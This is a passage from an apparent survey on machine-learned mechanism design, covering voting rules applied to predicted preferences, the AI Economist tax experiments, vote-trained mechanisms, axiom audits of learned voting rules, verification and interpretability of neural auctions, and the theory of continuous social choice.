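Designers can also train a model only to predict how each person would rank the options, then use an ordinary program to apply the Kemeny rule, maximin or any other criterion to the predictions. No gradient has to pass through the criterion, so it can have steps, kinks or strict priorities. Tacchetti and colleagues describe work that combined surveys of stakeholders with a voting rule such as the Borda count. Researchers have used this approach to match charitable donations to recipients, prioritise patients for kidney transplants and decide what self-driving cars should do in fictitious moral dilemmas.

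The model has to keep people's preferences separate until the rule combines them. A single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons with the logistic loss has already combined their preferences, roughly by Borda count. Applying the Kemeny rule to its scores would only return the ranking those scores already give. A designer therefore needs enough data to predict the preferences of each person, or at least of each group with distinctive views.

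An exact rule can also give the wrong answer if the predictions are wrong. Three of the five neighbours prefer plan A to plan B. If a model predicts each neighbour's choice correctly 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, the predicted majority favours A only 78 per cent of the time. Independent errors matter less in a large population. If 60 per cent of a city prefers A, the same model predicts a share of about 58 per cent, still a clear majority. Systematic errors can still change the result in a large population. If the model assigns a fifth of A's supporters to B but classifies all of B's supporters correctly, A's predicted share falls to 48 per cent and B wins. The designer should therefore compare the errors for supporters of different options as well as checking average accuracy.

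Even perfect predictions of survey answers may not be what the designer needs, because the preferences people report don't always match their behaviour, as Tacchetti and colleagues note. For maximin, she also needs welfare levels that can be compared between people, which rankings do not contain. The program must also be able to find the best option, which is easy with a dozen plans for a plot of land but hard when the options are all the possible rankings of a thousand responses.

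This approach makes the ethical choice easy to see and change. A committee can keep the same predictions, replace the Borda count with the Copeland rule and see which decisions change, without any retraining.

### Search without the criterion's gradient

In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions at random, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to repeat those with above-average rewards. Training requires the slope of each action's probability but not of the reward, so the reward can be a step function.

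Suppose the toy network for the five ballots earns a reward of 1 if the plan it chooses beats both others by majority, and 0 otherwise. At the start, it chooses each plan with probability 1/3, so the average reward is 1/3. Choosing A earns 1, which raises A's score, while choosing B or C earns 0, which lowers the chosen plan's score. Averaged over many draws, the slopes are +2/9 for A and −1/9 for each of the others. Training therefore moves the network towards A, whereas training on satisfaction points moved it towards B.

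Using the exact criterion as a reward works only if the search finds good outcomes often enough. With ten options, a reward of 1 for the exact Kemeny ranking and 0 for anything else would be almost useless, because a random ranking is correct about once in 3.6 million draws. Rewarding rankings for fewer pairwise disagreements with the voters has the same optimum and lets the computer compare any two draws, but the search may still stop at an inferior ranking.

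Evolutionary search scores a set of whole mechanisms on the exact criterion, discards the worst and creates new candidates by altering the best. The candidates can be short programs, with a language model proposing the changes. People can read these programs and may be able to prove that one satisfies an axiom. Either way, the search needs a fast way to score many candidates, and it stalls if they all get the same score. A designer may also score candidates with a smooth substitute out of habit, even though the search does not need one.

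### The AI Economist and its exchange rate

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) used reinforcement learning to design taxes for a simulated economy. Four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. Some agents earn more per house than others. At the start of each tax year, a planner, another neural network, sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The simulation then shares the revenue equally among the agents. Each agent learns to maximise its own utility, which rises with coins and falls with work, while the planner learns to maximise social welfare.

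Zheng and colleagues emphasise that the planner's objective does not have to be differentiable, so they could have trained the planner to maximise the utility of the worst-off agent. One of the two objectives they used was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is a version of one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and equals 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one agent has everything.

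Multiplying equality by output sets an exchange rate between them. Suppose four agents have 5, 15, 30 and 50 coins in one economy and 10, 12, 18 and 20 in another. The first economy has equality of 0.5 and output of 100, so it scores 50. The second has equality of 0.8 and output of 60, so it scores 48. The first ranks higher under the product, but the second ranks higher under maximin because its poorest agent has twice as much.

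Zheng's formulas also imply something that the words "equality times productivity" do not suggest. With four agents, the product is equal to

2 × lowest + 4/3 × second-lowest + 2/3 × third-lowest,

where each term refers to an agent's coins. The richest agent's coins have no weight. If she had 100 coins instead of 50 in the first economy, output would rise to 150, equality would fall to a third, and the product would still be 50. Taking coins from her therefore costs the planner nothing unless she responds by working or trading less. The formula also ignores how hard the agents work, although work reduces their utility.

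The other objective, an average of the agents' utilities weighted by the inverse of their incomes, does count the burden of work. Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes with a stylised version of American federal income tax and with the Saez tax, a formula for optimal rates from economic theory. The Saez tax always scored higher than the federal tax on weighted utility, but the federal tax often scored higher on the product. In one setting with four agents, the learned taxes beat the Saez tax by 8 per cent on weighted utility and 12 per cent on the product. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent.

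Accounts of the learned tax rates differ. Tacchetti and colleagues report marginal rates above 50 per cent at all income levels and up to 80 per cent on lower incomes, and call the policy regressive and politically unpalatable. Zheng's group, in the 2021 paper, describes a schedule that is neither progressive nor regressive, with the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest in the adjacent brackets. The schedules varied with the objective and the layout of the simulated world, so the two accounts may refer to different versions or settings of the experiment.

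Poor agents can end up better off even when low incomes face high marginal rates. Suppose the rate is 80 per cent on the first 10 coins and 50 per cent on the rest, and two agents earn 10 and 100. They pay 8 and 53 and each receives half of the revenue, so they end up with 32.5 and 77.5. The poorer agent gains 22.5 coins, although the tax takes most of her own earnings. Someone who objects to this schedule may be objecting to the weak reward for work rather than to the final distribution, which is all that equality times productivity measures.

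An exact objective is only as good as the simulation used to calculate it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the AI Economist's welfare ranking depends on the choice of welfare function and could change if people behaved in ways the simulation leaves out. The simulated agents learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years, but they could not emigrate or vote. The search also took a lot of computation, with training running for about a billion simulated steps. Zheng and colleagues had to introduce labour costs and taxes gradually because the planner and the agents kept adapting to each other.

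### Votes as the target

A designer who does not want to choose a formula for welfare can train a mechanism to be popular. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, did this with an investment game for four people. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group. Each player decided how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a mechanism divided it among the players.

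The researchers compared their learned mechanism with three rules. The table shows what each rule pays in one round if the richer player contributes 5 of her 10 coins and the other three each contribute both of their coins, which makes a fund of 17.6. The last column gives the share of real players' votes that the learned mechanism won against each rule, over all the endowments tested.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets | Votes for the learned mechanism |
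|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of her endowment that each player contributes | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

The liberal egalitarian rule favours the poorer players, but the richer one gets back only half of what she put in. In the experiments, richer players contributed less under this rule when the others had less, which reduced the fund for everyone. The learned mechanism also paid people according to the fraction they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of her endowment. In the most unequal groups, it won 47.4 per cent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not reliably different from half.

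Training on real people would have taken too long, so Koster and colleagues trained networks to imitate how earlier participants had played. They added a formula for votes, based on their finding that payouts relative to endowments predicted votes best. If *d* is a player's total relative payout under one mechanism minus her total under the other, she votes for the first with probability σ(1.4*d*). The learned mechanism maximised the sum of these probabilities.

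This target is also smooth, and it can disagree with majority rule. Suppose three players do slightly better under mechanism X than under its rival (*d* = 0.29) and the fourth does much worse (*d* = −4). The formula gives each of the three a 60 per cent chance of voting for X and the fourth almost none. The total is 1.8 votes out of 4, so X loses in training even though three of the four players do better under it. The formula forecasts votes well if people with a slight preference really do vote almost at random. If they reliably vote for whatever pays them more, it gives strong preferences extra weight that they would not have under majority rule. Koster and colleagues report that the learned policy was similar for a wide range of slopes in the formula, so the exact slope of 1.4 probably mattered little.

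Each mechanism's chance of running the experiment's final round equalled its share of the group's votes, which removed any reason to vote strategically. That round therefore did not use majority rule either, although the paper describes the contest as a majoritarian election.

Koster and colleagues also trained a mechanism on simulated players who maximised their own returns instead of imitating people. When endowments were unequal, this mechanism paid mainly the three poorer players. Richer players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. In a vote between the two, 57.2 per cent of participants chose the mechanism trained on human behaviour. In another test, 61 former players practised dividing the fund for about an hour and earned money for each vote they won. New players preferred the learned mechanism to these human referees by 62.4 per cent to 37.6.

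*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed two of the assumptions. Its method needs no rival mechanisms during training, and it learns from data how people vote. Groups play two games under the same mechanism and vote for the one they preferred. The games differ only in how people happen to play, but the votes still show which outcomes people like. The researchers fit models of contributions and votes to these data, train the mechanism to win simulated elections against copies of itself, and repeat the process with new participants. The project took seven rounds with 1,656 people in total and cost about 40,000 dollars. It used roughly a quarter as many games as the earlier project and arrived at a similar policy.

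The final mechanism won 54.3 per cent of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. The reported *p*-value was below 0.06, just short of the usual 0.05 threshold, so the evidence that people prefer it is suggestive at best. Balaguer and colleagues warn that the method is safe only where people can try unfinished mechanisms without serious harm, which rules out most decisions about income or health care.

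### Does training on votes avoid a value judgement?

Koster and colleagues argue that their approach spares researchers from choosing an objective for each problem. Unlike Zheng's group, they don't have to set an exchange rate between equality and output, but someone still has to decide who votes, what they vote on and how to count the votes.

The voters in these experiments were online workers in Britain and the United States who had just played the game for money. Each had learned what a mechanism did by playing ten rounds under it, and knew how it had affected her earnings. People who voted before learning their endowments, or after hearing arguments for each rule, might have chosen differently. Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge that training on votes offers only a limited version of democracy, without deliberation, institutions or representatives.

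The make-up of each group also affected the result. Three of the four players had the smaller endowment whenever endowments differed, so a mechanism could win by helping the poor at the expense of the rich. Koster and colleagues say that this makes the tyranny of the majority less of a concern in their game, because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged in plausible income distributions. With three rich players and one poor one, the same objective would reward a mechanism for pleasing the rich. Their formula for votes also favours helping the poor, since moving one coin from a player with an endowment of 10 to one with an endowment of 2 lowers the first player's relative payout by 0.1 and raises the second's by 0.5.

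Training on votes moves the value judgement from which outcome is fair to which procedure should decide. This may be an improvement, since people who disagree about fair shares often agree on how to settle them. But training on votes is a poor way to protect a minority whose claims are valid whether or not they are popular. Koster and colleagues suggest adding terms to the objective to protect minorities, much as laws do, though the designer would then have to decide how many votes to give up for that protection.

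### Comparing and combining the approaches

| Approach | Guarantee | Main cost | What the designer still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the requirement in | Holds for every input, but covers only that requirement | Needs a structure with a proof, which may exclude better mechanisms | What to optimise within the structure |
| Apply an exact rule to predicted preferences | Exact for the predictions, which may be wrong | Data on each person or group, and a search through the options | The rule, and whose preferences to predict |
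| Search without the criterion's gradient | None for the result, though the score is exact in each simulated case | Many trials, often in a simulation | The criterion, and what the simulation includes |
| Train on votes | None, though new participants can test the mechanism's popularity | Repeated experiments with people | The voters, the voting rule and what they experience |

Designers can combine these approaches. In the investment game, suppose a designer believes that every player should receive at least a tenth of the fund, however unpopular that is. She can give each of the four players 10 per cent automatically and let the network divide only the remaining 60 per cent. The minimum then holds whatever the network's parameters, and she can train the network on votes without deciding how much majority support would be enough to override it. She still has to defend the choice of a tenth,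 and the guarantee will make it harder for the mechanism to punish players who contribute nothing.

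## Testing what a trained mechanism does

A designer has to test a trained mechanism for any property she did not build into it. Average performance is a weak test, because a mechanism can score well on average and still do the opposite of what the criterion requires in one recognisable type of case.

### An audit, step by step

The audit should start with cases small enough to compute the exact rule. Five voters can rank three options in 7,776 ways, so a computer can check them all. Suppose the criterion is majority rule, but the network has learned the Borda count. A Condorcet winner exists in 7,236 of these elections, and the Borda count puts it first in all but 60 of them, though in 780 it shares first place. If shared first places count as correct, the network would look more than 99 per cent accurate. The 60 exceptions all match the neighbours' ballots except for the names of the voters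 and options. A common pattern like this suggests a bias rather than incomplete training, which would be more likely to scatter errors over unrelated elections.

The auditor can check why the network's outcome differs from the exact rule's by computing the substitute objective for both. If the network's outcome scores better, the objective caused the difference. If the exact rule's outcome scores better, training stopped too early.

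The next step is to repeat the training at several temperatures, starting each colder run from the previous result. If the errors become rarer as the temperature falls, smoothing was causing them, as with the soft minimum that sacrifices one person in ten until its sharpness exceeds 2.3. Errors that remain at low temperatures can mean that training has stalled, or that the objective approaches the wrong rule, as the soft Copeland loss does. Comparing the scores of the two outcomes again distinguishes these explanations.

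If the criterion uses welfare levels, the auditor should change the units and the zero point, neither of which affects a maximin ranking. At a sharpness of 2, the Kolm-Pollak form ranks policy X (one person at 1 and nine at 5) above policy Y (all ten at 2). If every welfare level doubles, X gets 3.15 and Y gets 4, so the order reverses. Under the Atkinson form with *p* = −1, X gets 3.57 and Y gets 2 at the original levels. Subtracting 0.9 from every level reverses that order too, with X at 0.82 and Y at 1.1. Either reversal means that the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of units or zero point.

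Duplicating options or people tests whether a mechanism responds to their number when it should not. Copies of an option can change the winner in reward learning, and copies of people can have a similar effect on a soft minimum. At a sharpness of 3, policy Y beats X by 2 to 1.77. If two exact copies of each of the nine better-off people join the group, X rises to 2.11 and wins. Maximin still favours Y, because nobody's welfare has changed. But extra voters should count under majority rule, so the auditor has to work out the correct response from the criterion before running the test.

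An auditor can use near-ties to measure the size of a bias. Suppose 100 voters rank the options either A, B, C or B, C, A, and the auditor moves one voter at a time from the second ranking to the first. Majority rule switches from B to A when A has 51 supporters, and the Borda count switches at 67. If a network's switching point varies around 51 from one training run to the next, the network is imprecise, but if it is always near 67, the network requires a two-thirds majority for A without anyone having decided that it should.

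Finally, the auditor should repeat these tests on populations unlike the training data. Anil and Bao report that their learned voting rules generalise well to unseen distributions of voters' utilities and unseen election sizes. But good average accuracy in a new population can hide the same reversals. The neighbours' pattern appears in fewer than one in a hundred five-voter elections when all rankings are equally likely, but it could appear in every election in a town divided into two camps.

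### Accurate networks that break the rules' principles

In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained three types of network to imitate plurality (which picks the option ranked first on the most ballots), the Borda count and the Copeland rule. An ordinary network with four layers of 128 units took the ballots as one long list of numbers. A convolutional network, a type often used for images, took them as a grid. The third network turned each ballot into a list of numbers and averaged the lists, so the order of the voters could not affect the result. Each network trained on about three million elections with up to 77 voters and 7 options.

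The researchers then checked each axiom on 400 simulated elections. To test equal treatment of options, they renamed the options in 50 random ways and counted a violation if any renaming changed the outcome. When all rankings were equally likely, the averaging network trained on plurality picked exactly the right winners in 95.4 per cent of elections but passed the renaming test in 80.5 per cent. The other two types also often failed to treat voters equally. Every network satisfied Pareto optimality.

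The renaming test is stricter than the accuracy test, since one error in 50 renamed versions is enough to fail. If errors were independent and had a 4.6 per cent chance of occurring on each version, only about one election in ten would pass. The actual pass rate is much higher, which suggests that the errors cluster in certain elections that an auditor could look for. Even if a mechanism passes on all 400 elections, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.7 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

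The networks did not learn the axioms from examples. Training them on copies of elections with renamed options or reordered voters improved equal treatment no more reliably than training them on the same number of new elections.

A network can also learn a rule closer to the Borda count than to its intended target. In an earlier experiment described by Hornischer and Terzopoulou, Burka and colleagues trained networks on at most 3,000 elections. With three options and seven voters, a network trained on plurality matched the Borda winners 95 per cent of the time and the plurality winners only 86 per cent. When the training elections had a Condorcet winner, the network was closer to the Borda count with up to 1,000 examples and closer to the Copeland rule only with more. Anil and Bao's networks did match each rule almost perfectly when they had enough data. An auditor should still compare a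 trained rule with the Borda count as well as with its intended target, especially when data are scarce.

### Training on the axioms themselves

In a further experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained the networks by penalising violations of the axioms directly, without giving them a rule to imitate. The Pareto penalty, for example, adds up the network's estimated chances of electing options that every voter ranks below some other option. Another axiom, independence, requires that a losing option keep losing as long as no voter changes her ranking of it relative to the current winner. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that no rule can satisfy independence, Pareto optimality and equal treatment of voters in every election, so training could at best make violations rare.

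The table gives the percentage of tested elections in which each rule or network satisfied each axiom. The elections had up to 55 voters and 5 options, and all rankings were equally likely. Every rule and network scored 100% on Pareto optimality.

| Rule or network | Equal treatment of voters | Equal treatment of options | Condorcet winner elected | Independence | Average, including Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
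| Plurality | 100 | 100 | 80.2 | 28.5 | 81.8 |
| Borda | 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 37.2 | 86.5 |
| Copeland | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28.0 | 85.6 |
| Kemeny | 100 | 100 | 100 | 39.2 | 87.9 |
| Ordinary network | 77.8 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 39.5 | 77.1 |
| Averaging network | 100 | 72.5 | 94.2 | 41.8 | 81.7 |
| Averaging network, output averaged over renamings | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 41.2 | 87.6 |

The ordinary network was penalized for treating voters unequally but still did so in more than a fifth of elections. The averaging network needed no such penalty. To make it treat options equally too, the researchers ran it on every renaming of the options, up to 120, and averaged the results. They describe a related 2024 system, DeepVoting, by Matone and colleagues, whose networks give each option a probability of winning. With a suitable encoding of the ballots and some adjustments to the output, DeepVoting produced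 new rules with better axiomatic properties in elections with up to 7 options and 29 voters.

The best network in the table is a new rule, and its winners differed from those of each known rule in at least about nine per cent of elections. But it fails to elect the Condorcet winner in 3.2 per cent of the elections that have one, although its training penalised this failure. The Copeland and Kemeny rules always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, so a designer who believes in majority rule would do better to use one of them.

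The average in the last column is itself a substitute objective. It ranks the Borda count above the Copeland rule because Borda satisfies independence more often, even though Borda sometimes fails to elect the majority winner. Anyone who selects a rule by its average score has decided how many violations of one axiom count as much as one violation of another.

### When the exact rule is a poor yardstick

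The table also shows that established rules have faults. The Kemeny rule violated independence in about 60 per cent of the test elections, and a trained mechanism that imitated it perfectly would do the same. Agreement with an exact rule is therefore good evidence only if the designer endorses what that rule does.

Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, study rules that elect committees. They point out that a rule may fail an axiom in theory but rarely violate it in practice, so they measure how often violations occur. They test populations ranging from voters who all agree to voters with random rankings, and they also test real ballots from the PrefLib archive. They report that the results vary greatly with the population, and that networks trained to minimise violations can violate the axioms less often than traditional rules.

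Fewer violations do not always make a better rule, because the axioms can conflict. Suppose 100 voters elect a committee of three. Sixty rank *a*, *b* and *c* above everyone else, and the other forty do the same for *d*, *e* and *f*. Two of the axioms that Caiata and colleagues use conflict here. Fixed majority requires the committee to be *a*, *b* and *c*, because more than half the voters rank these three highest. Justified representation requires that at least one of the forty get a candidate she approves of, because they make up more than a third of the voters and agree on their candidates. Every possible committee violates at least one of these axioms, so counting violations can't settle whether the majority should take every seat.

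### Formal verification of a small auction

Tests on samples can find violations but cannot prove that there are none. A computer can sometimes prove this for very small networks. Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) do so in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* for single-item auctions without lotteries, with two to five bidders whose values are correlated.

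In such an auction, the computer only has to check that a winner who raises her bid still wins if the other bids stay the same. If this always holds, Myerson's theory gives the payment that makes the auction truthful, which is the lowest bid that would still have won.

The network has two layers of 20 units. Each unit returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so a yes-or-no variable can record which case applies, and the remaining calculations are linear. The researchers can therefore write the check as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with both continuous and yes-or-no variables. It searches for the largest gap between a bid with which a bidder wins and a higher bid with which she loses. With five bidders, the proof requires 25 programs, one for each way each bidder could lose the item. If none finds a gap, no bidder can gain by lying, whatever the others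 bid, even in cases unlike the training data.

On the randomly generated distributions, two-bidder networks passed at the first attempt, and with more bidders at least six out of ten training runs passed. When a network fails, the program returns the bids that cause the violation, and the designer can use them for further training. Guo and colleagues also give a repair that always works. During the auction, another program finds the highest bid with which the apparent winner would have lost, and she gets the item only if she bids more than that. On two distributions that the researchers designed to be difficult, the repair and further training raised the best revenue from 0.435 to 0.444 on one and from 0.452 to 0.463 on the other.

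Size is the main limitation. Each program contains two copies of the network, one for the lower bid and one for the higher, so it needs a yes-or-no variable for each of 80 units. The researchers also verified a version of RegretNet with 50 units in each layer, which needs 200 of these variables. With five bidders, checking one of these auctions took between 21 and 100 minutes. An exact benchmark for revenue is even harder to get. With two bidders and bids rounded to hundredths, a computer finds the optimal auction in seconds, but the method does not scale to three bidders.

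For larger auctions, Guo and colleagues compare revenue with an upper limit that no truthful auction may be able to reach. Their networks fell short of it by an average of 0.26 per cent with two bidders and 0.87 per cent with five. With five bidders, the verified version of RegretNet fell short by 2.8 per cent, and a second-price auction with a well-chosen minimum price did slightly better, at 2.4 per cent. Guo and colleagues did little to tune RegretNet, but the comparison suggests that some of the revenue reported for penalised auctions depends on violating truthfulness.

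A successful proof shows only that one particular network is truthful. The auction may still earn little or treat bidders unfairly, and this version of the check does not cover bundles of different items.

Guo and colleagues also propose auditing other mechanisms by training a small network to imitate them and then verifying the network. This certifies only the imitation, so an auditor who relied on it could miss violations in the original. In their own results, the rule that the networks imitate usually lets some winners lose by bidding more, but the networks pass because they are too small to reproduce these exceptions.

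### Looking inside a trained auction

Formal verification is impractical for most large networks, but researchers can still examine the networks' internal calculations. In *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) study CITransNet, the auction network that uses extra information about bidders and items. Their main example has two bidders and five items.

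The researchers examine a layer where the network represents each pairing of a bidder with an item by 64 numbers, which have no obvious meaning individually. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild these numbers from a dictionary of 512 features, using at most 32 at a time. Replacing the original numbers with the rebuilt ones barely changes the auction. On average, the probabilities of winning change by a total of 0.003 per auction, and payments by 0.0005.

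A language model then describes when each feature is active and links it to an economic quantity such as revenue, total welfare or a bidder's utility. To test the descriptions, the researchers ask the model, in a separate session, to predict which features are active in new auctions. With equal numbers of active and inactive cases, 63 per cent of its positive predictions were correct, and it found 67 per cent of the active cases. Guessing would get about 50 per cent on both measures. Some descriptions led to worse predictions than guessing. For one feature described as marking low utility, only 35 per cent of the positive predictions were correct.

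In the more informative test, Kong and colleagues change the auction by removing, halving or doubling a feature, then observe what happens to the quantity linked to it. For 165 of the 512 features, the quantity moves consistently in the predicted direction, but many of these effects are tiny. Among the twelve features they highlight, increasing one by its normal strength raises a bidder's utility by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while another changes its linked quantity by less than a two-thousandth of a standard deviation.

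Changing features also affects the incentive to lie. Of the 165 features, 26 raised measured regret as they grew stronger and 17 lowered it. Doubling the feature with the largest effect on utility raised average regret by 0.033. An auditor could use such results to decide where to look for profitable lies, but the regret figures come from a search that may miss some of those lies.

For a single item and two bidders, the researchers could compare a separately trained network with Myerson's optimal auction, which sometimes leaves the item unsold. One feature tracks this decision closely. If we draw at random one auction in which Myerson's rule sells the item and one in which it does not, the feature is stronger in the first about 96 per cent of the time. But removing the feature increased the average error in the allocation by only 0.002, so most of the decision must also depend on something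 else.

Inspection of this kind can show that a particular feature influences a particular outcome, but it cannot establish that a mechanism is truthful or unbiased. The dictionary is an approximation, and the researchers test only the quantities they chose to measure, which include revenue, welfare and incentives but not equal treatment of bidders. To test for equal treatment, an auditor could swap all the information the network has about the two bidders and check that their items and payments swap too.

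## Deciding whether a departure is acceptable

An audit can show where a mechanism departs from its designer's criterion, but the designer still has to decide whether to accept the departure. The decision depends on how large the departure is, why people disagree, and whether she thinks one value may be traded for another.

### Approximation or ethical choice

On one view, a substitute objective is an approximation like any other. Welfare measurements are rough, so it makes little sense to insist on exact agreement with a criterion, and a designer can often limit the error in advance. Maximizing a soft minimum of sharpness α, for example, leaves the worst-off of *n* people at most (ln *n*)/α below the best level that any available outcome could guarantee. If that limit is smaller than the error in measuring welfare, there is little reason to object to the substitute.

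Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, argue that solving a problem approximately involves value judgements, as do many other steps in optimisation. A designer who replaces a hard problem with an easier one gives up some accuracy to save computing time, and this affects the decision whether or not she thought about it. They don't claim that such steps are always wrong, and they note that optimisation researchers usually state their guarantees precisely. They object when people hide the replacement and call the result optimal.

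A relaxation, strictly defined, is an easier problem that allows every solution the original allowed and, when the aim is to minimise a loss, never gives any of them a higher loss. The exact optimum therefore cannot be better than the relaxed one. Maximin maximises instead, and the Kolm-Pollak form is a relaxation of it because it never falls below the true minimum. At a sharpness of 2, it gives policy X (one person at 1 and nine at 5) a value of 2.15 and policy Y (all ten at 2) a value of 2. The designer therefore knows, without solving the exact problem, that neither policy leaves the worst-off person above 2.15. Policy X leaves her at 1, so it is at most 1.15 short of the best possible. The actual shortfall is 1, because policy Y leaves her at 2. The smooth Kemeny loss is not a relaxation, because it adds a penalty even for pairs in the right order, so its optimum provides no such bound.

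On either view, a designer needs to know what her mechanism does at the temperature she used in training. The links that An and Du describe between smooth losses and voting rules hold only as the smoothing vanishes, but designers train at a finite temperature. Replacing the smooth steps with exact ones after training does not reach that limit, because the parameters still come from the smooth objective.

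At that temperature, the size of the error can be a poor guide to its importance. On the neighbours' five ballots, a difference of less than one per cent in the logistic loss determines whether the majority winner comes first. The criterion "choose the majority winner" also doesn't measure how close a losing option came. A designer who says B is almost as good as A because it lost by only one vote has added her own measure, which she would have to defend.

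But the choice of temperature isn't always an ethical matter. If welfare comes in whole numbers, the soft minimum ranks outcomes for ten people exactly as leximin does at any sharpness above ln 10, so raising the sharpness from 3 to 5 doesn't change the ranking. A reasonable rule is that the temperature needs an ethical defence if it changes the outcome in a case that could arise in practice. A designer may decide on reflection that the substitute ranks outcomes better, in which case she should adopt the substitute as her criterion and argue for it openly.

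### Noise and conflict

Whether the logistic loss makes a mistake on the five ballots depends on why the neighbours disagree. Ge and colleagues explain that fitting a reward by maximum likelihood belongs to a tradition that treats people's preferences as noisy estimates of a single truth.

Suppose the neighbours all want the plan that is least likely to flood, and they disagree only because they are imperfect judges. In Condorcet's model of noisy voting, each pair on which a ballot disagrees with the true ranking multiplies the ballot's probability by some number φ below 1. The better the judges, the lower φ is. If all six rankings are equally likely beforehand, the ballots give these probabilities:

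- A is best with a probability proportional to φ⁴ + φ⁹.
- B is best with a probability proportional to φ⁵ + φ⁶.

Each exponent is the number of disagreements between the ballots and one of the two rankings that put a given plan first. When φ is 0.5, A has a 57 per cent chance of being the best plan and B has 42 per cent. When φ is 0.8, B leads by 44 per cent to 41, and the lead changes at about 0.68. So if the neighbours are poor judges, B is more likely to be the best plan, and overruling the majority to choose it is not a bias. If they disagree because some want a playground and others want quiet, there is no true ranking and φ does not measure anything.

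A designer can't show that a departure is acceptable just by pointing out that her loss is a likelihood. Any rule that assigns each ballot a penalty for each possible ranking, treats the options alike and picks the ranking with the lowest total penalty is a maximum-likelihood estimate if we assume that a ballot's probability is proportional to *e*^(−penalty). A designer can therefore choose such a rule first and then construct a noise model to fit it. Laufer and colleagues similarly argue that a suitable choice of objective and constraints can make any decision optimal.

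Asking some people the same question twice can help the designer tell noise from conflict. Suppose 60 per cent of answers favour A over B. If everyone is equally unsure and picks A 60 per cent of the time, a person who answers twice will give the same answer only 52 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, everyone will give the same answer both times. A dataset with one answer per person looks the same in both cases, so the designer needs the repeat answers. Consistent answers don't prove a difference in values, because people can be consistently wrong about a fact. The designer could give them the relevant facts and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

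An and Du cite Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that two-way comparisons may not be enough to separate groups with different preferences, and propose richer feedback, such as a third possible answer. Real disagreements often combine variation in each person's own answers with differences between people. A designer can then treat the first as noise, estimate what each person prefers, and combine those preferences using a voting rule she is willing to defend.

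### Continuity as a value

Some people may want a mechanism to be smooth even if it trains easily without smoothing. Ballots contain mistakes, and when one ballot can reverse a decision, the losing side has a reason to contest every ballot. Hollender and Kraiczy had a similar worry about a reward that switches completely when two per cent of voters change sides.

This is an argument for outcomes that change gradually with people's reports, whereas gradient descent needs an objective that changes gradually with the network's parameters. A network trained on the smooth logistic loss still switches abruptly from A to B when their scores cross. The median rule for placing a facility on a line needs no training, yet if one person moves her report by a metre, the facility moves by at most a metre. When the options are indivisible, a rule that sometimes picks A and sometimes B has to switch abruptly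 at some point, unless it uses a lottery.

Scoring rules give an option points for its position on each ballot. In 1975, H. Peyton Young proved that they are the only rules for choosing winners that treat voters alike, treat options alike and satisfy consistency and another kind of continuity. This continuity means that if a group chooses a single winner, enough copies of that group will outvote any other group of fixed size.

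The Copeland rule lacks this property. Suppose a million voters rank three options *a*, *c*, *b* and another million rank them *b*, *a*, *c*. Option *a* beats *c* unanimously and ties with *b*, while *b* and *c* also tie, so *a* is the Copeland winner. One more voter with the ranking *b*, *a*, *c* breaks both ties and makes *b* the winner, no matter how many voters there are in the two equal groups. The Borda count still chooses *a*, by about three million points to two million. A designer who finds that one voter's power absurd has a reason to prefer a scoring rule. But Young's axiom does not support smooth objectives in general, because plurality also satisfies it, and a single vote can change the plurality winner.

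### Chichilnisky's theorem

In some settings, continuity conflicts with requirements that seem hard to give up. *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences* (Chichilnisky, 1980) traced part of the difficulty of collective choice to the shape of the space of possible preferences. *Social Aggregation Rules and Continuity* (Chichilnisky, 1982) proved that no continuous rule for smooth preferences can both treat everyone alike and respect unanimity, which means returning any preference that everyone shares.

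Lauwers (1999) sets out the assumptions in *Topological social choice*. The options form a continuous region, such as the possible levels of spending on parks and roads. Everyone's preferences are smooth, and nobody reaches a point where she wants no further change. The rule uses only the direction of each preference, not its strength, and must return a preference of the same kind. In the simplest case, each person always wants to move in one fixed compass direction, and the rule must choose a direction for the group.

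Suppose Ann and Ben each name a direction. Always going north is continuous and treats them alike, but ignores their agreement if both say east. Averaging their bearings treats them alike and respects unanimity, but if Ann says 359° and Ben says 1°, the average is 180°, due south, although both want almost due north. A third rule from Lauwers is continuous and respects unanimity. It follows Ann when the two point in opposite directions and shifts weight to Ben as their directions come together. The rule treats them unequally, and whatever direction Ben names, Ann can get any result she wants by choosing what to report.

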